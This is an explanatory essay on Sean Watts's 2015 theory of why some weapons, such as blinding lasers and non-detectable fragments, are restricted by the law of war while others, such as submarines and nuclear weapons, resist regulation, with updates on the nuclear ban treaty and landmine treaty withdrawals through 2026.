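# Sean Watts on why some weapons are restricted by the law of war and others resist regulation

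## The question Watts asked, and why general principles do not answer it

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict. Some of its rules protect people, such as prisoners and the wounded, and others limit weapons. States have agreed to ban lasers built to blind and ammunition whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. But in 1930 they rejected a British proposal to ban submarines, and the limits they did accept on submarine warfare collapsed in the Second World War. The American legal scholar Sean Watts set out to explain such differences in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), an article in the journal International Law Studies.

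Watts was then a professor at Creighton University School of Law and a lieutenant colonel in the legal branch of the US Army Reserve. He now holds the chair of constitutional and military law at the US Military Academy at West Point, according to Texas Tech University's *Sean Watts* (2025), and co-directs the academy's Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare.

The article grew out of a workshop on future weapons technology that the US Naval War College and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held in February 2015. Watts credits a talk there by Eric Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, with inspiring some of its ideas. Governments and campaigners spend years, money and goodwill on weapons treaties that may fail, and Watts wanted a way to judge a treaty's chances before they start. He thought no existing theory explained how weapons law develops. He therefore examined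 attempts to regulate thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear arms, and looked for traits associated with success or failure, paying particular attention to what States had disagreed about at weapons conferences.

### Two ways to regulate a weapon

States limit weapons partly through general principles, which apply to weapons of every kind and age. A State that fields a new weapon does not have to sign anything for the principles to cover it. Watts calls this a form of standing consent.

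The alternative is specific regulation, in which a treaty or customary rule bans or limits one named weapon or family of weapons. Such a rule may cover only use, or also possession, production and transfer. Specific regulation takes far more deliberate effort because States have to consent to each rule separately.

Watts treats three principles as the most relevant to weapons. The principle of unnecessary suffering forbids weapons that injure combatants more than the military purpose requires. Discrimination, which many lawyers call distinction, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and military targets from civilian objects. It also forbids weapons that attackers cannot aim at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot contain. Military manuals give the German V-1 flying bomb and the Scud missile as examples of the first kind, and bacteriological weapons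 as an example of the second. Honour forbids treachery, such as killing under a false flag of truce. Poison is the weapon lawyers have most consistently linked with dishonour, but when government experts met in 1974, most preferred to condemn treacherous uses of a weapon rather than call any weapon treacherous in itself.

Watts finds the Martens Clause similarly open-ended. The clause, which dates from 1899, appeals to "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". Lawyers have variously read it as an independent legal standard, a reference to other rules, an aid to interpretation, or not law at all.

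States apply the principles mainly through internal legal reviews of their own weapons. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to conduct these reviews. The State that wants a weapon therefore usually decides whether it is lawful. An outside court may not be able to settle the question either. In 1996 the International Court of Justice confirmed that the principles of discrimination and unnecessary suffering apply to nuclear weapons, but said it could not definitively conclude whether those weapons are lawful.

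### A century of argument over unnecessary suffering

Practically every State accepts the principle of unnecessary suffering, but States have never agreed on what it forbids. Its modern history begins with the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned explosive projectiles under 400 grams. The drafters reasoned that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling soldiers is enough to achieve it. They concluded that arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" exceed that object.

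Later drafters had to turn this reasoning into a rule, and the English wording kept changing. The Brussels Declaration of 1874, a draft that never became binding, prohibited weapons "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering. The English translation of the 1899 Hague Regulations used "of a nature to cause". The 1907 translation went back to "calculated", and Additional Protocol I returned to "of a nature" in 1977.

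The choice of wording matters to a lawyer reviewing a weapon. Suppose engineers design a shell to pierce armour, and it turns out to leave tank crews with wounds no surgeon can treat. The shell probably passes under "calculated to cause", since nobody intended those wounds. It may fail under "of a nature to cause", because the reviewer must consider the injuries it is likely to cause in normal use.

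Much of this trouble is an accident of translation. The authentic text of the Hague Regulations is French, and Meyrowitz (1994), in *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, points out that the two French phrases behind the English ones mean exactly the same thing. Meyrowitz was more troubled that "unnecessary suffering" covers only pain, while the French *maux superflus* also covers needless deaths and material damage.

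Even a perfect translation would leave the hard question of what the suffering is superfluous to. Meyrowitz compares it with what is necessary, but then has to ask what purpose it must be necessary for. Some of the experts who met in the 1970s objected to the whole phrase, arguing that all suffering in war is unnecessary.

In 1997 the ICRC tried to settle the matter with hospital records. Its SIrUS project (the letters stand for "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering") proposed to judge weapons by their effects on the body, leaving aside both their technology and their makers' intentions. Coupland (1998), in *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"*, set out the method. The project's experts took the injuries that ordinary bullets, shells and grenades cause as a baseline, using military publications and an ICRC database of 26,636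 war-wounded hospital patients. They then proposed four criteria. A weapon would cause unnecessary suffering if its design foreseeably produced any one of these:

- a specific disease, abnormal bodily or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement;
- the death of more than 25 per cent of its victims in the field, or of more than 5 per cent in hospital;
- grade 3 wounds, the largest on the Red Cross's three-grade scale;
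- effects for which there is no well-recognised and proven treatment.

In the baseline data, among patients who reached hospital within a day of injury, 4.0 per cent of those with fragment wounds and 4.6 per cent of those with bullet wounds died. A limit of 5 per cent therefore keeps ordinary weapons just within the law. Grade 3 wounds made up 8.3 per cent of the first wounds on record from fragments and 9.9 per cent of those from bullets.

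Coupland reported that at least one criterion fitted every weapon that States had already prohibited. The method guaranteed half of this result, because weapons in common use set the standard and so were bound to meet it. The group also left buried anti-personnel mines out of the baseline, although armies had laid them in enormous numbers. Coupland justified this by arguing that such a mine typically takes off a foot or leg because of how it works, whereas a bullet may strike anywhere.

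Watts recounts that States objected to a test based on effects alone and questioned the data. The data came from ICRC hospitals rather than military ones, so most of the wounded were civilians, without the medics, equipment and first aid that accompany an army. The figures were therefore an imperfect guide to what happens to soldiers, whom the principle chiefly protects. The four criteria also measured only suffering, while the legal question is whether the suffering exceeds the military need. By 1999 the ICRC was proposing that States look for these effects and then weigh them against a weapon's military usefulness, which brought back the old uncertainty. By 2001 it had abandoned the project.

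Criminal law has the same gap. The 1998 Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to use weapons of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, but only if a comprehensive prohibition covers the weapon and States have listed it in an annex. When Watts wrote, States had not produced an annex.

### From the principles to the weapons themselves

Watts's argument starts from this vagueness. If States cannot agree on what a principle means, nobody can use it to predict which weapons they will agree to restrict. Later in the article, however, he calls the three principles "the primary indicators" of regulatory success, and cites non-detectable fragments, biological weapons and poison as weapons that plainly offended one of them. The two positions are consistent if the principles settle only the obvious cases, and Watts does say that forecasting is exceptionally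 difficult "in all but the most obvious cases".

Jensen (2015), in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling*, a companion article in the same volume, puts more trust in the general principles of the law of armed conflict (LOAC, another name for the law of war). Jensen argues that existing law already guides States towards lawful designs, and that they should resist banning a technology before they know what it can do. In part, the two scholars are asking different questions. A principle might help one government design a lawful weapon without helping anyone predict which treaties many governments will sign. But they also disagree about how much restraint the principles impose, since Watts thinks their ambiguity greatly limits their power to make war more humane.

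Watts then looks at what States have done with specific rules and finds a mixed record. Some agreements came quickly and lasted, some well-funded campaigns failed, and other agreements passed in peacetime but proved worthless in war.

Much of the recent history involves the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention is a framework to which the parties can attach protocols, each regulating one kind of weapon, and it contains no rules about any weapon itself. The parties meet periodically to consider new protocols. Adding one requires consensus among all the parties, so a single government can block a text that every other government wants. The consensus rule is onerous, but without it several States, including the United States, would not have come to the conferences that led to the convention.

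By 2015 the CCW had produced bans on non-detectable fragments and blinding lasers, limits on landmines and incendiary weapons, and duties concerning unexploded munitions. The parties had also debated small-calibre bullets, fuel-air explosives and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, but reached consensus on none. Norway took cluster munitions to a separate negotiation, which allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed and produced a ban in 2008.

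Watts accepts that politics explains much of why some weapons are regulated and others are not. Military, cultural, historical and religious factors may outweigh any property of the weapon, and timing and even personalities can decide whether a negotiation succeeds. He claims that the weapons' properties explain part of the rest. The CCW lends this some support. In 1980 the same States, under the same consensus rule, banned non-detectable fragments with hardly any dispute but agreed only to limits on incendiaries, so the forum cannot explain the difference.

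From this come the two terms in Watts's title. A regulation-tolerant weapon is one on which States have accepted, or are likely to accept, specific regulation. A regulation-resistant weapon is one on which they have refused or ignored it, or are likely to. Watts names six properties that help to tell them apart:

- Effectiveness: how far the weapon gives access to enemies who were out of reach, or brings dominance or victory.
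- Novelty: how far it lacks a recognisable ancestor among accepted weapons.
- Deployment: how widely armed forces have acquired, fielded and integrated it.
- Medical compatibility: whether military and field hospitals can treat its wounds by their usual methods.
- Disruptiveness: how far it threatens an existing military or social order.
- Notoriety: how strongly the public disapproves of it, by instinct or after a campaign.

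Watts acknowledges that medical compatibility is closely related to the SIrUS criteria. But he uses it only as a clue to what States will accept, and does not claim that it decides what is lawful.

Watts drew the six properties from the same histories he uses to illustrate them, so their fit with those histories is weak evidence for the theory. New cases are a better test, and Watts took one up in *Autonomous weapons* (2016), which discusses weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

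### What counts as success

Any such test needs a measure of success, and Watts uses several without choosing between them. He sometimes looks at whether States agreed on a text, sometimes at who has ratified it, above all whether the militarily significant States have, and sometimes at whether anyone obeyed the rule in war.

These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon. In 1936 a group of States led by Britain and the United States adopted a rule that no warship, including a submarine, could sink a merchant vessel before bringing its passengers and crew to safety, unless the vessel resisted or refused to stop. More States ratified this rule than had ratified its 1930 predecessor, but no major naval power followed it in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German naval chief Karl Dönitz had broken the rules but did not punish him for doing so.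 The submarine was therefore regulation-tolerant in 1936 if measured by agreement, but highly resistant if measured by observance, and Watts classes it as resistant.

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines outright, had 162 parties when Watts wrote, but China, India, Russia and the United States were not among them. The ban is a success if measured by the number of governments that joined, but it looks much weaker if measured by how many of the large armies that might use mines are bound by it. The CCW's consensus rule narrows this gap because no protocol can pass if a major power that belongs to the convention objects, but the rule also keeps many proposals from passing.

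Observance is hard to judge in the case of blinding lasers. The 1995 protocol had 104 parties by 2015, many of them militarily significant, but States had adopted it before any of them had deployed the weapon. Complying with such a ban is hard to compare with complying with a rule that requires a navy to stop sinking ships in the middle of a war. A forecast that States will tolerate rules on a new weapon is unclear in the same way unless the forecaster specifies whether tolerating the rules means signing them, ratifying them or obeying them in combat.

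## Military value: effectiveness and disruptiveness

Watts thinks effectiveness may be the most important of the six properties. Armies acquire weapons to impose their will on an enemy, and he finds that States have rarely given up a truly effective one for humanitarian reasons. He suspects that States may have banned non-detectable fragments and chemical and biological weapons as much because of their limited usefulness as because of the suffering they cause.

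Effectiveness takes two forms: access to enemies who were out of reach, and dominance in a battle or a whole war.

### Access: incendiaries and balloons

Incendiary weapons, such as flamethrowers and napalm bombs, are the main example of access. Soldiers in a bunker or cave are safe from most bullets and shell fragments, but burning liquid can go round corners and through small openings, and it spreads further if the defences catch fire. Gas can also get into a fortification, but Watts ranks it well below portable incendiaries because it is expensive, acts slowly, and may linger or drift back over the troops who released it.

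Governments tried to ban incendiaries long before the CCW existed. At the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932–34, Britain proposed banning their use, production and stockpiling. All the States present reportedly supported the idea, but the conference collapsed without adopting a ban. After the fire-bombing of the Second World War and the use of napalm in later conflicts, many States called for a ban again in the early 1970s.

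In 1980 states settled for CCW Protocol III, which forbids attackers to drop incendiaries from aircraft on a military target inside a concentration of civilians. For incendiaries launched in other ways, the target must be clearly separated from the civilians, and attackers must take precautions to protect them. The protocol does not limit the burning of enemy soldiers, so only the general principle of unnecessary suffering protects them. Watts thinks this omission greatly weakens the argument that incendiaries inherently breach that principle.

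Watts explains the outcome largely by the access that incendiaries give. But he also writes that people have "deeply debated" their military value, and that their chief characteristic may be psychological. The apparent unanimity of the 1930s is also awkward for his explanation, since it suggests that governments can support giving up a useful weapon in peacetime, at least before they have to keep the promise.

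The same reasoning applies to the vehicles that carry weapons. In 1899 the First Hague Peace Conference banned the dropping of projectiles and explosives from balloons for five years. States renewed the declaration in 1907, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia, which had joined the first version, did not ratify the new one. The 1907 declaration is technically still in force, but it did not significantly restrain bombing in later wars. Governments turned instead to rules on what aircraft could attack. Watts therefore predicts that States will probably also resist limits on new means of delivery.

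The balloon ban is useful evidence because the technology changed while States were deciding. The Wright brothers did not fly until 1903, so governments gave up very little by agreeing to the ban in 1899. By 1907 they had more to lose, and several major powers dropped out.

### Dominance: nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the clearest example of dominance. Watts credits it with deciding the war against Japan, or at least greatly shortening it. Nuclear-armed States have since kept nuclear weapons out of one negotiation after another. Proposals to cover them under the 1925 Geneva Protocol or the 1949 Geneva Conventions failed. When France and Britain joined Additional Protocol I, they declared that its new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons, and the United States made a similar declaration when it signed. Several NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own, including Canada, Germany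 and Italy, took the same view. The United States accepted, however, that the general principles of discrimination and unnecessary suffering apply to nuclear weapons.

Watts calls the power of nuclear weapons to win a war "highly debatable" now that an enemy may have them too. He attributes the refusal to accept rules on these weapons to a belief that they can win a war, or that nothing else will deter an enemy from using them.

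### Disruptiveness: the crossbow and the submarine

Powers that owe their position to one technology have good reason to outlaw a disruptive weapon that might make that technology obsolete. Watts thinks this motive has led to as many campaigns for regulation as humanitarian concern has, but that few if any of them succeeded. He therefore treats disruptiveness as an especially strong sign that a weapon will resist regulation.

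The best-known case is the crossbow. By the eleventh century its bolt could pierce the armour of the best-equipped knight, and a conscript needed little training to shoot it. It threatened the mounted nobility's place in society as well as on the battlefield. In the usual account, the Second Lateran Council under Pope Innocent II banned the weapon in 1139. The German ruler Conrad III reportedly made its use a capital offence. Neither measure lasted, and by the fourteenth century the crossbow was a standard weapon in Europe. Castle owners required their tenants to own one, and some cities made ownership a condition of citizenship.

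The evidence for the council's ban is weaker than the ban's fame suggests. In the translation that Watts quotes, the canon forbids the "deadly and God-detested art of slingers and archers" against Christians and Catholics. It does not name the crossbow or forbid archery against anyone else. One commentary argues that the canon was about betting on archery at tournaments, in which case the most famous failed ban on a disruptive weapon was not a weapons ban. Watts says in a footnote that he lacks the background to judge either reading.

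Rulers also tried to keep firearms away from commoners. English and French laws of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries set a minimum income for owning a gun. Japan's rulers monopolized firearms to destroy them and protect the samurai. In a history that Watts cites, Noel Perrin describes this as a "reversion to the sword". A government may be able to suppress a disruptive weapon within its own territory, but rival States find it much harder to do so by agreement.

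Submarines give the theory firmer support because the negotiations are on record. Early submarines carried mostly the same guns and torpedoes as surface ships, but they could attack shipping that a strong fleet protected, and Britain had the most to lose. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, the American delegate Elihu Root proposed rules for attacks on merchant ships. Like the later 1936 rule, they required an attacker to bring passengers and crew to safety before sinking a ship. A submarine that could not stop and search a ship under the rules had to let it go. But a submarine that surfaces to search a ship loses the concealment that protects it, and it has hardly any room for survivors, so the rules would have made submarines much less useful against trade.

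The military lawyer W. Hays Parks, on whose history Watts relies, reports that the American delegation received 400,000 letters and telegrams from the public calling for limits on submarines and 4,000 in favour of their free use. Governments, however, saw at once that the rules were impractical, and they worried about which ships would count as merchant vessels. France refused to ratify the treaty, and it never came into force.

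In 1930 Britain proposed a complete ban on submarines. The United States supported it, but Japan and others refused, and the London conference fell back on the 1922 rules. Few States ratified them, and Japan had announced its withdrawal by 1936. The rules were restated that year but collapsed in the Second World War, and Parks found that at least two powers departed from them immediately.

Parks thought the naval powers were using humanitarian rules to achieve what they had failed to achieve through arms control, and to shift the balance of power at sea. He also thought the rules may have been bound to fail because submarines were so effective. Watts takes up both explanations, so the submarine case counts as evidence for both effectiveness and disruptiveness.

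### Gas, germs and poison

Chemical weapons are a hard case for the idea that effective weapons resist regulation. In 1899 States banned projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas, before armies had fielded such weapons widely. In the First World War the two sides fired an estimated 66 million gas shells, which spread more than 124,000 tons of chemical agents and affected over a million soldiers. The scale of this use suggests that armies considered gas useful. Yet States banned its use again in 1925, and in 1993 they also banned its production and possession.

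Watts argues that gas never proved decisive. It was mainly useful for terrorising, and against prepared troops it could only harass or briefly delay. States could therefore give it up without losing much military capability.

This explains some of the history but not the 1899 ban, because nobody yet knew how well gas would work. The United States withheld its support partly because of that uncertainty. The major powers attached reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol. France's, for example, freed it from its obligations towards any enemy that broke the Protocol. The powers evidently still saw some value in gas, at least as a threat.

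Watts writes that chemical weapons can "hamstring the most efficient and powerful armed forces". He cites research in which soldiers made 17 to 23 per cent more mental errors after seven hours of heat in protective clothing. A weapon that lets a poor army impair a rich one in this way is both useful and disruptive, and both qualities should have made it resist regulation.

Limited usefulness also does not explain why the comprehensive ban on chemical weapons took until 1993. Watts points to the Iran–Iraq war, which renewed the demand for a treaty, and to the easing of the Cold War, which made inspections feasible. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military studies at the University of Copenhagen, gives more weight to institutions. Trabucco argues that the ban grew strong because the 1993 convention gave an international organisation intrusive powers of inspection,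 which reinforced a taboo against chemical weapons. However, Trabucco largely agrees with Watts on the general pattern, observing that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it is central to military power.

Watts groups biological weapons with gas as weapons of little military value, yet he also describes them as cheap, potent, suited to surprise and extremely difficult to defend against. Japan's use of them in the Second World War may have caused as many as 500,000 casualties in China. Their great weakness is that nobody can control an epidemic, which may spread to the attacker's own side.

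"Effective" must mean useful for defeating an enemy at an acceptable risk, not merely destructive. By that definition, the 1925 ban on bacteriological warfare and the 1972 convention against developing and stockpiling biological weapons fit the theory, but only imperfectly, because most military powers reportedly built up large biological arsenals during the Cold War.

Poison is a difficult case for the idea that States resist bans on disruptive weapons. Greek custom, an ancient Indian code and the Romans all forbade it, and the Hague Regulations of 1899 made the ban part of a treaty. Yet people feared poison partly because it let the weak overturn the strong, often by assassinating their leaders. Watts admits the difficulty, and replies that poison disrupted politics more than it disrupted open combat.

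The reply conflicts with Watts's own definition of disruptiveness, which includes threats to the social order, and with his use of the crossbow's threat to the nobility as evidence. If political upheaval does not count, only the crossbow's effects in battle can count as evidence. Poison also had some use in battle. A history of Alexander the Great's invasion of India describes defenders whose poisoned swords made accidental scratches cause the same suffering as severe wounds. A better answer, which Watts also gives, is that poison's other traits, such as the revulsion it causes, outweighed its disruptiveness.

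### Whether the explanation is circular

These cases suggest that the argument may be circular. If the only evidence that a weapon is effective is that States refuse to give it up, its effectiveness cannot explain their refusal. And if every successful ban is taken as evidence that the weapon was not much use, no ban could count against the theory.

One objection is that Watts judges nuclear and chemical weapons by different standards. For nuclear weapons, he relies on "perceived war-winning effectiveness", so their possessors' belief that they can win wars is enough. For gas, he relies on its record in the First World War. But the armies that fired 66 million gas shells must have believed gas was worth using, so if belief is the test, gas should have been highly resistant to regulation in 1918. If Watts judged nuclear weapons by their combat record too, his case would rest on two bombings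 in 1945 of a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

A forecaster can avoid circular reasoning by judging a weapon on evidence that exists before States negotiate, such as its results in combat and the defences against it. German submarines had sunk thousands of merchant ships by 1918, so an observer in 1922 had good reason to doubt that navies would obey Root's rules. The evidence on gas was less clear. By 1918 soldiers had masks and gas had not won the war, but both sides were still using it heavily. A forecast based on this evidence would have been uncertain, so the ban that followed supports the theory only modestly.

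Watts notes that campaigners now publish detailed studies of how well weapons work, such as studies of cluster bombs that fail to explode. These studies can be used to measure a weapon's effectiveness independently of whether a treaty succeeds.

### What disruptiveness adds

Disruptiveness overlaps heavily with effectiveness, because a weapon can hardly overturn a military order unless it works. But disruptiveness also depends on who stands to gain. A better tank may be highly effective and still leave the strongest army strongest, whereas a submarine lets a weaker navy threaten a stronger one. Knowing who gains helps a forecaster guess which governments will propose rules and which will suspect the proposers' motives.

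It is less clear whether disruptiveness helps predict which weapons resist regulation. Effectiveness alone would have predicted the failure of the rules on crossbows and submarines. To show that disruptiveness matters separately, Watts would need a weapon of little military use that resisted regulation because it was disruptive. His survey contains no clear example, and the closest, poison, was banned by States.

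Nuclear weapons also complicate his claim that powerful States seldom succeed in using law to preserve a military advantage. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons while almost every other State has renounced them. Only four other States have them today. The NPT is relevant even though it is an arms control treaty and does not regulate conduct in war, because the claim is about limiting other States' access to weapons and Watts includes other treaties that ban possession.

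### The 2017 treaty on nuclear weapons

In 2015 Watts wrote that only the most general principles of the law of war regulated nuclear weapons. Two years later, States adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021. It forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. At the end of November 2026 it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report on allAfrica. Together these are just over half of the 197 States counted in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW*.

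No nuclear-armed State has joined the nuclear weapons ban treaty. All nine stayed away from its first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. NATO members, South Korea, Australia and Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection, also stayed away. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists these absences.

The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises had already rejected the treaty in a joint statement at the UN General Assembly's 2018 session, as TASS reported. In the statement, which the UK government published, they said they would not sign or ratify the treaty and denied that it contributes to customary international law. The denial matters because custom can bind States that never signed a treaty, although a State that consistently objects while a customary rule is forming is usually not bound by it.

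The treaty makes the 2015 description out of date, since a specific rule now binds 75 States. One of its articles, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), sets out how to verify that a State has given up its nuclear weapons. But the States that have nuclear weapons still refuse specific limits on using them, as Watts would have expected. Their refusal supports his framework only modestly, because their earlier statements already suggested that they would refuse.

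Other restraints have since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to allAfrica, the UN General Assembly's president said that for the first time since 1972, no binding limits remained.

The ban's supporters are now challenging the belief that nuclear weapons are useful, which in the framework's terms means disputing their effectiveness. The supporters' review conference ended with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). However, the governments they most need to persuade did not attend.

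## Novelty, deployment, medical compatibility and notoriety, and how the six are weighed

The novelty of gas shells, meaning their lack of a recognisable predecessor, may partly explain why they were banned in 1899. Their military value does not explain the ban.

Watts finds that novelty can make a weapon either easier or harder to regulate. States accepted early limits on aerial bombing, gas and germ warfare but resisted early limits on submarines, nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. By 2015, he thought most governments preferred to see what a new technology could do before accepting rules on it.

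To explain the mixed record, Watts cites the historian Robert O'Connell, who argued that soldiers judge a weapon by its ancestry. They readily accept a missile because it descends from the catapult shot, and a naval cruiser because it descends from the trireme, the oared warship of the ancient Mediterranean. They tend to suppress weapons with no such lineage. Watts adds that officers could once act on these preferences directly, because they attended the conferences of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries that wrote much of the law of war, and other delegates deferred to them on weapons. Officers have a smaller role in making the law today, so their reactions to novelty should have less influence.

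Projectile weapons, submarines, gas and aircraft all met this hostility at first. All but gas became standard equipment, so a weapon's ancestry seems to predict soldiers' first reaction better than it predicts how the law eventually treats the weapon. The American naval officer Alfred Mahan made a similar point at the 1899 Hague conference, remarking that people always call new weapons barbarous and then adopt them.

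Whether a weapon has predecessors also depends on how one describes it. An early submarine could be described as a new kind of vessel or as a torpedo boat that could dive, and a forecaster could reach either prediction about its regulation by choosing the description.

### Deployment

Watts finds that States are more willing to ban a weapon that few of them have fielded. They resist banning one that many have fielded, although they may accept limits on its use.

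Blinding lasers are the usual example of an early ban. Sweden proposed one during the original CCW negotiations, but other States rejected it. They disagreed about whether blinding a soldier causes unnecessary suffering and feared that a ban would also cover the lasers armies use to measure distances and mark targets. Between 1989 and 1991, the Red Cross held expert meetings on what a laser does to the eye and how sudden blindness affects a soldier's later life. The 1995 protocol addressed the fear about other lasers by banning only those "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The US Army reportedly had at least ten laser weapons in development at the time, but armies seem to have wanted such weapons mainly to disable optical sensors.

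Watts admits that the link between low deployment and regulation is "tenuous", because States are unlikely to field a weapon that plainly breaks the law's principles. If no army has a weapon, governments may already dislike it or see little use for it, and either could also explain a ban.

Landmines show how a weapon's wide use affects its regulation. Armies laid hundreds of millions of them in the Second World War. The States that drafted the CCW could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, but they agreed with little argument on a protocol that restricted mines near civilians and required armies to record their minefields. In 1996 they added rules on making mines detectable and self-deactivating.

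The 1980 rules were easy to accept partly because negotiators took them largely from military doctrine. Watts thinks the two mine protocols add very little to what the principle of discrimination already required. States may therefore tolerate limits on a common weapon most readily when they match what well-run armies already do.

### Medical compatibility

Weapons tend to resist regulation when surgeons can treat the wounds they cause by the usual methods, and to tolerate it when surgeons can't.

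Surgeons find metal fragments with X-rays, but they may have to cut into the patient to search for glass ones. Hardly anyone disputed the CCW's ban on weapons that injure with fragments X-rays can't detect. The ban is one sentence long and had 115 parties by 2015.

Flechettes are small darts that a shell or explosive charge releases in large numbers. American troops in Vietnam used them to defend lightly held bases. Critics said the darts were indiscriminate, might bend or break up in the body, and travelled fast enough to injure through shock waves. Defenders replied that the wounds were no worse than those from other common projectiles. Every attempt at a ban failed. Watts counts flechette wounds as simple trauma, which field hospitals know how to treat.

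The contrast fits the theory, but effectiveness would explain it too, because weapons with undetectable fragments gave armies no special advantage, while flechettes were effective. Flechettes also complicate the claim about deployment. In the early 1970s the United States was the only State that admitted having them, and governments reportedly rejected a ban because so few armies used them that the weapon seemed too minor to negotiate about.

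The record on bullets is mixed. In 1863 Russian engineers developed an exploding bullet for use against ammunition wagons, and by 1867 they had a version that exploded in soft tissue. States renounced such bullets in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. In 1899 the Hague conference banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body. These "dum-dum" bullets had an exposed lead core or cuts in the hard jacket, and made much larger wounds.

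Britain opposed the 1899 ban because it wanted expanding bullets for colonial wars. British and American delegates also argued that armies would switch to larger calibres. The conference adopted the ban anyway, but only for wars between its parties, which is probably why Britain felt able to join in 1907. The United States never joined, although it has indicated that it would follow the rule in international conflicts.

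Both declarations were aimed at unusually severe wounds, so medical compatibility predicts that both should have lasted. States have mostly kept to the 1899 rule, with likely exceptions for cases such as hostage rescues, where a bullet that stays in its target is safer for bystanders. The 1868 rule has eroded as armies found new targets for exploding bullets, even though the wounds had not become easier to treat. Draft rules of the 1920s allowed exploding bullets by or against aircraft, and several armies later fielded exploding 12.7-millimetre rounds for use against light armoured vehicles. The only part of the rule that still binds every State is probably a ban on rounds designed or used to explode in the human body.

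Watts says that medical compatibility has "impressive predictive value", but he also writes that weapons that cause hard-to-treat wounds have been only "marginally more tolerant" of regulation. The weaker claim fits his cases better. States have restricted incendiary weapons without banning them, even though burns require intensive care. Many States have banned landmines and cluster munitions, which mostly cause physical trauma familiar to surgeons.

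### Notoriety and the two campaigns

Watts argues that patient lobbying can turn the public against even an effective, widely deployed weapon and make it regulation-tolerant. His evidence is the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of non-governmental organisations formed in 1992, wanted a complete ban, which the CCW's consensus rule made unattainable. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed the rule. In October 1996 he hosted a conference of 50 States in Ottawa, and at the end he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. In December 1997, 122 governments signed. The treaty forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and gives them four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear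 their minefields.

Armies value cluster munitions because one can cover an area that would otherwise take dozens of ordinary shells or bombs. But an estimated 5 to 30 per cent of bomblets fail to explode, and the duds attract children. In 2006 Israel fired as many as 4.6 million bomblets into southern Lebanon, and the duds killed perhaps 265 civilians over the next three years. Also in 2006, twenty-six States asked for a CCW protocol on cluster munitions. When the request failed, Norway began the separate talks that led to the 2008 convention.

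The 2008 convention bans cluster munitions outright but lets its parties fight alongside allies that still use them. Governments would not have accepted the text without this clause, and many NATO members joined. China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed out of both this convention and the mine ban. The two Koreas also stayed out of the mine ban, and Israel did not join the cluster munitions convention.

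Besides arousing disgust at anti-personnel mines, campaigners questioned their military value. In a 1996 study, the Red Cross questioned whether the mines were useful enough to justify the casualties, lost flexibility and lost local support for the army using them. Some governments may have signed the ban because the public hated mines, and others because they had come to think they were giving up little.

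### The two bans since 2015

Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counted 166 parties to the mine ban, four more than ten years earlier, and 31 States outside it. Five parties then left, each six months after giving notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). That leaves 161 parties, although Global Rift gives 162. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

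All five States border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. They argued that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed their security, as a speaker explained in UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Ukraine could not leave because the treaty does not let a State withdraw while it is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, but the other parties replied that the treaty does not permit suspension.

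American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed several times. Watts cited a 2014 announcement that the United States would stop producing and acquiring them as a sign that even States outside the ban were accepting limits, "if only as a matter of policy". In 2020 the White House cancelled the restrictions from that period, saying they could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". President Biden restored most of them in 2022, but in 2024 he approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine to help slow Russian advances, according to *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024).

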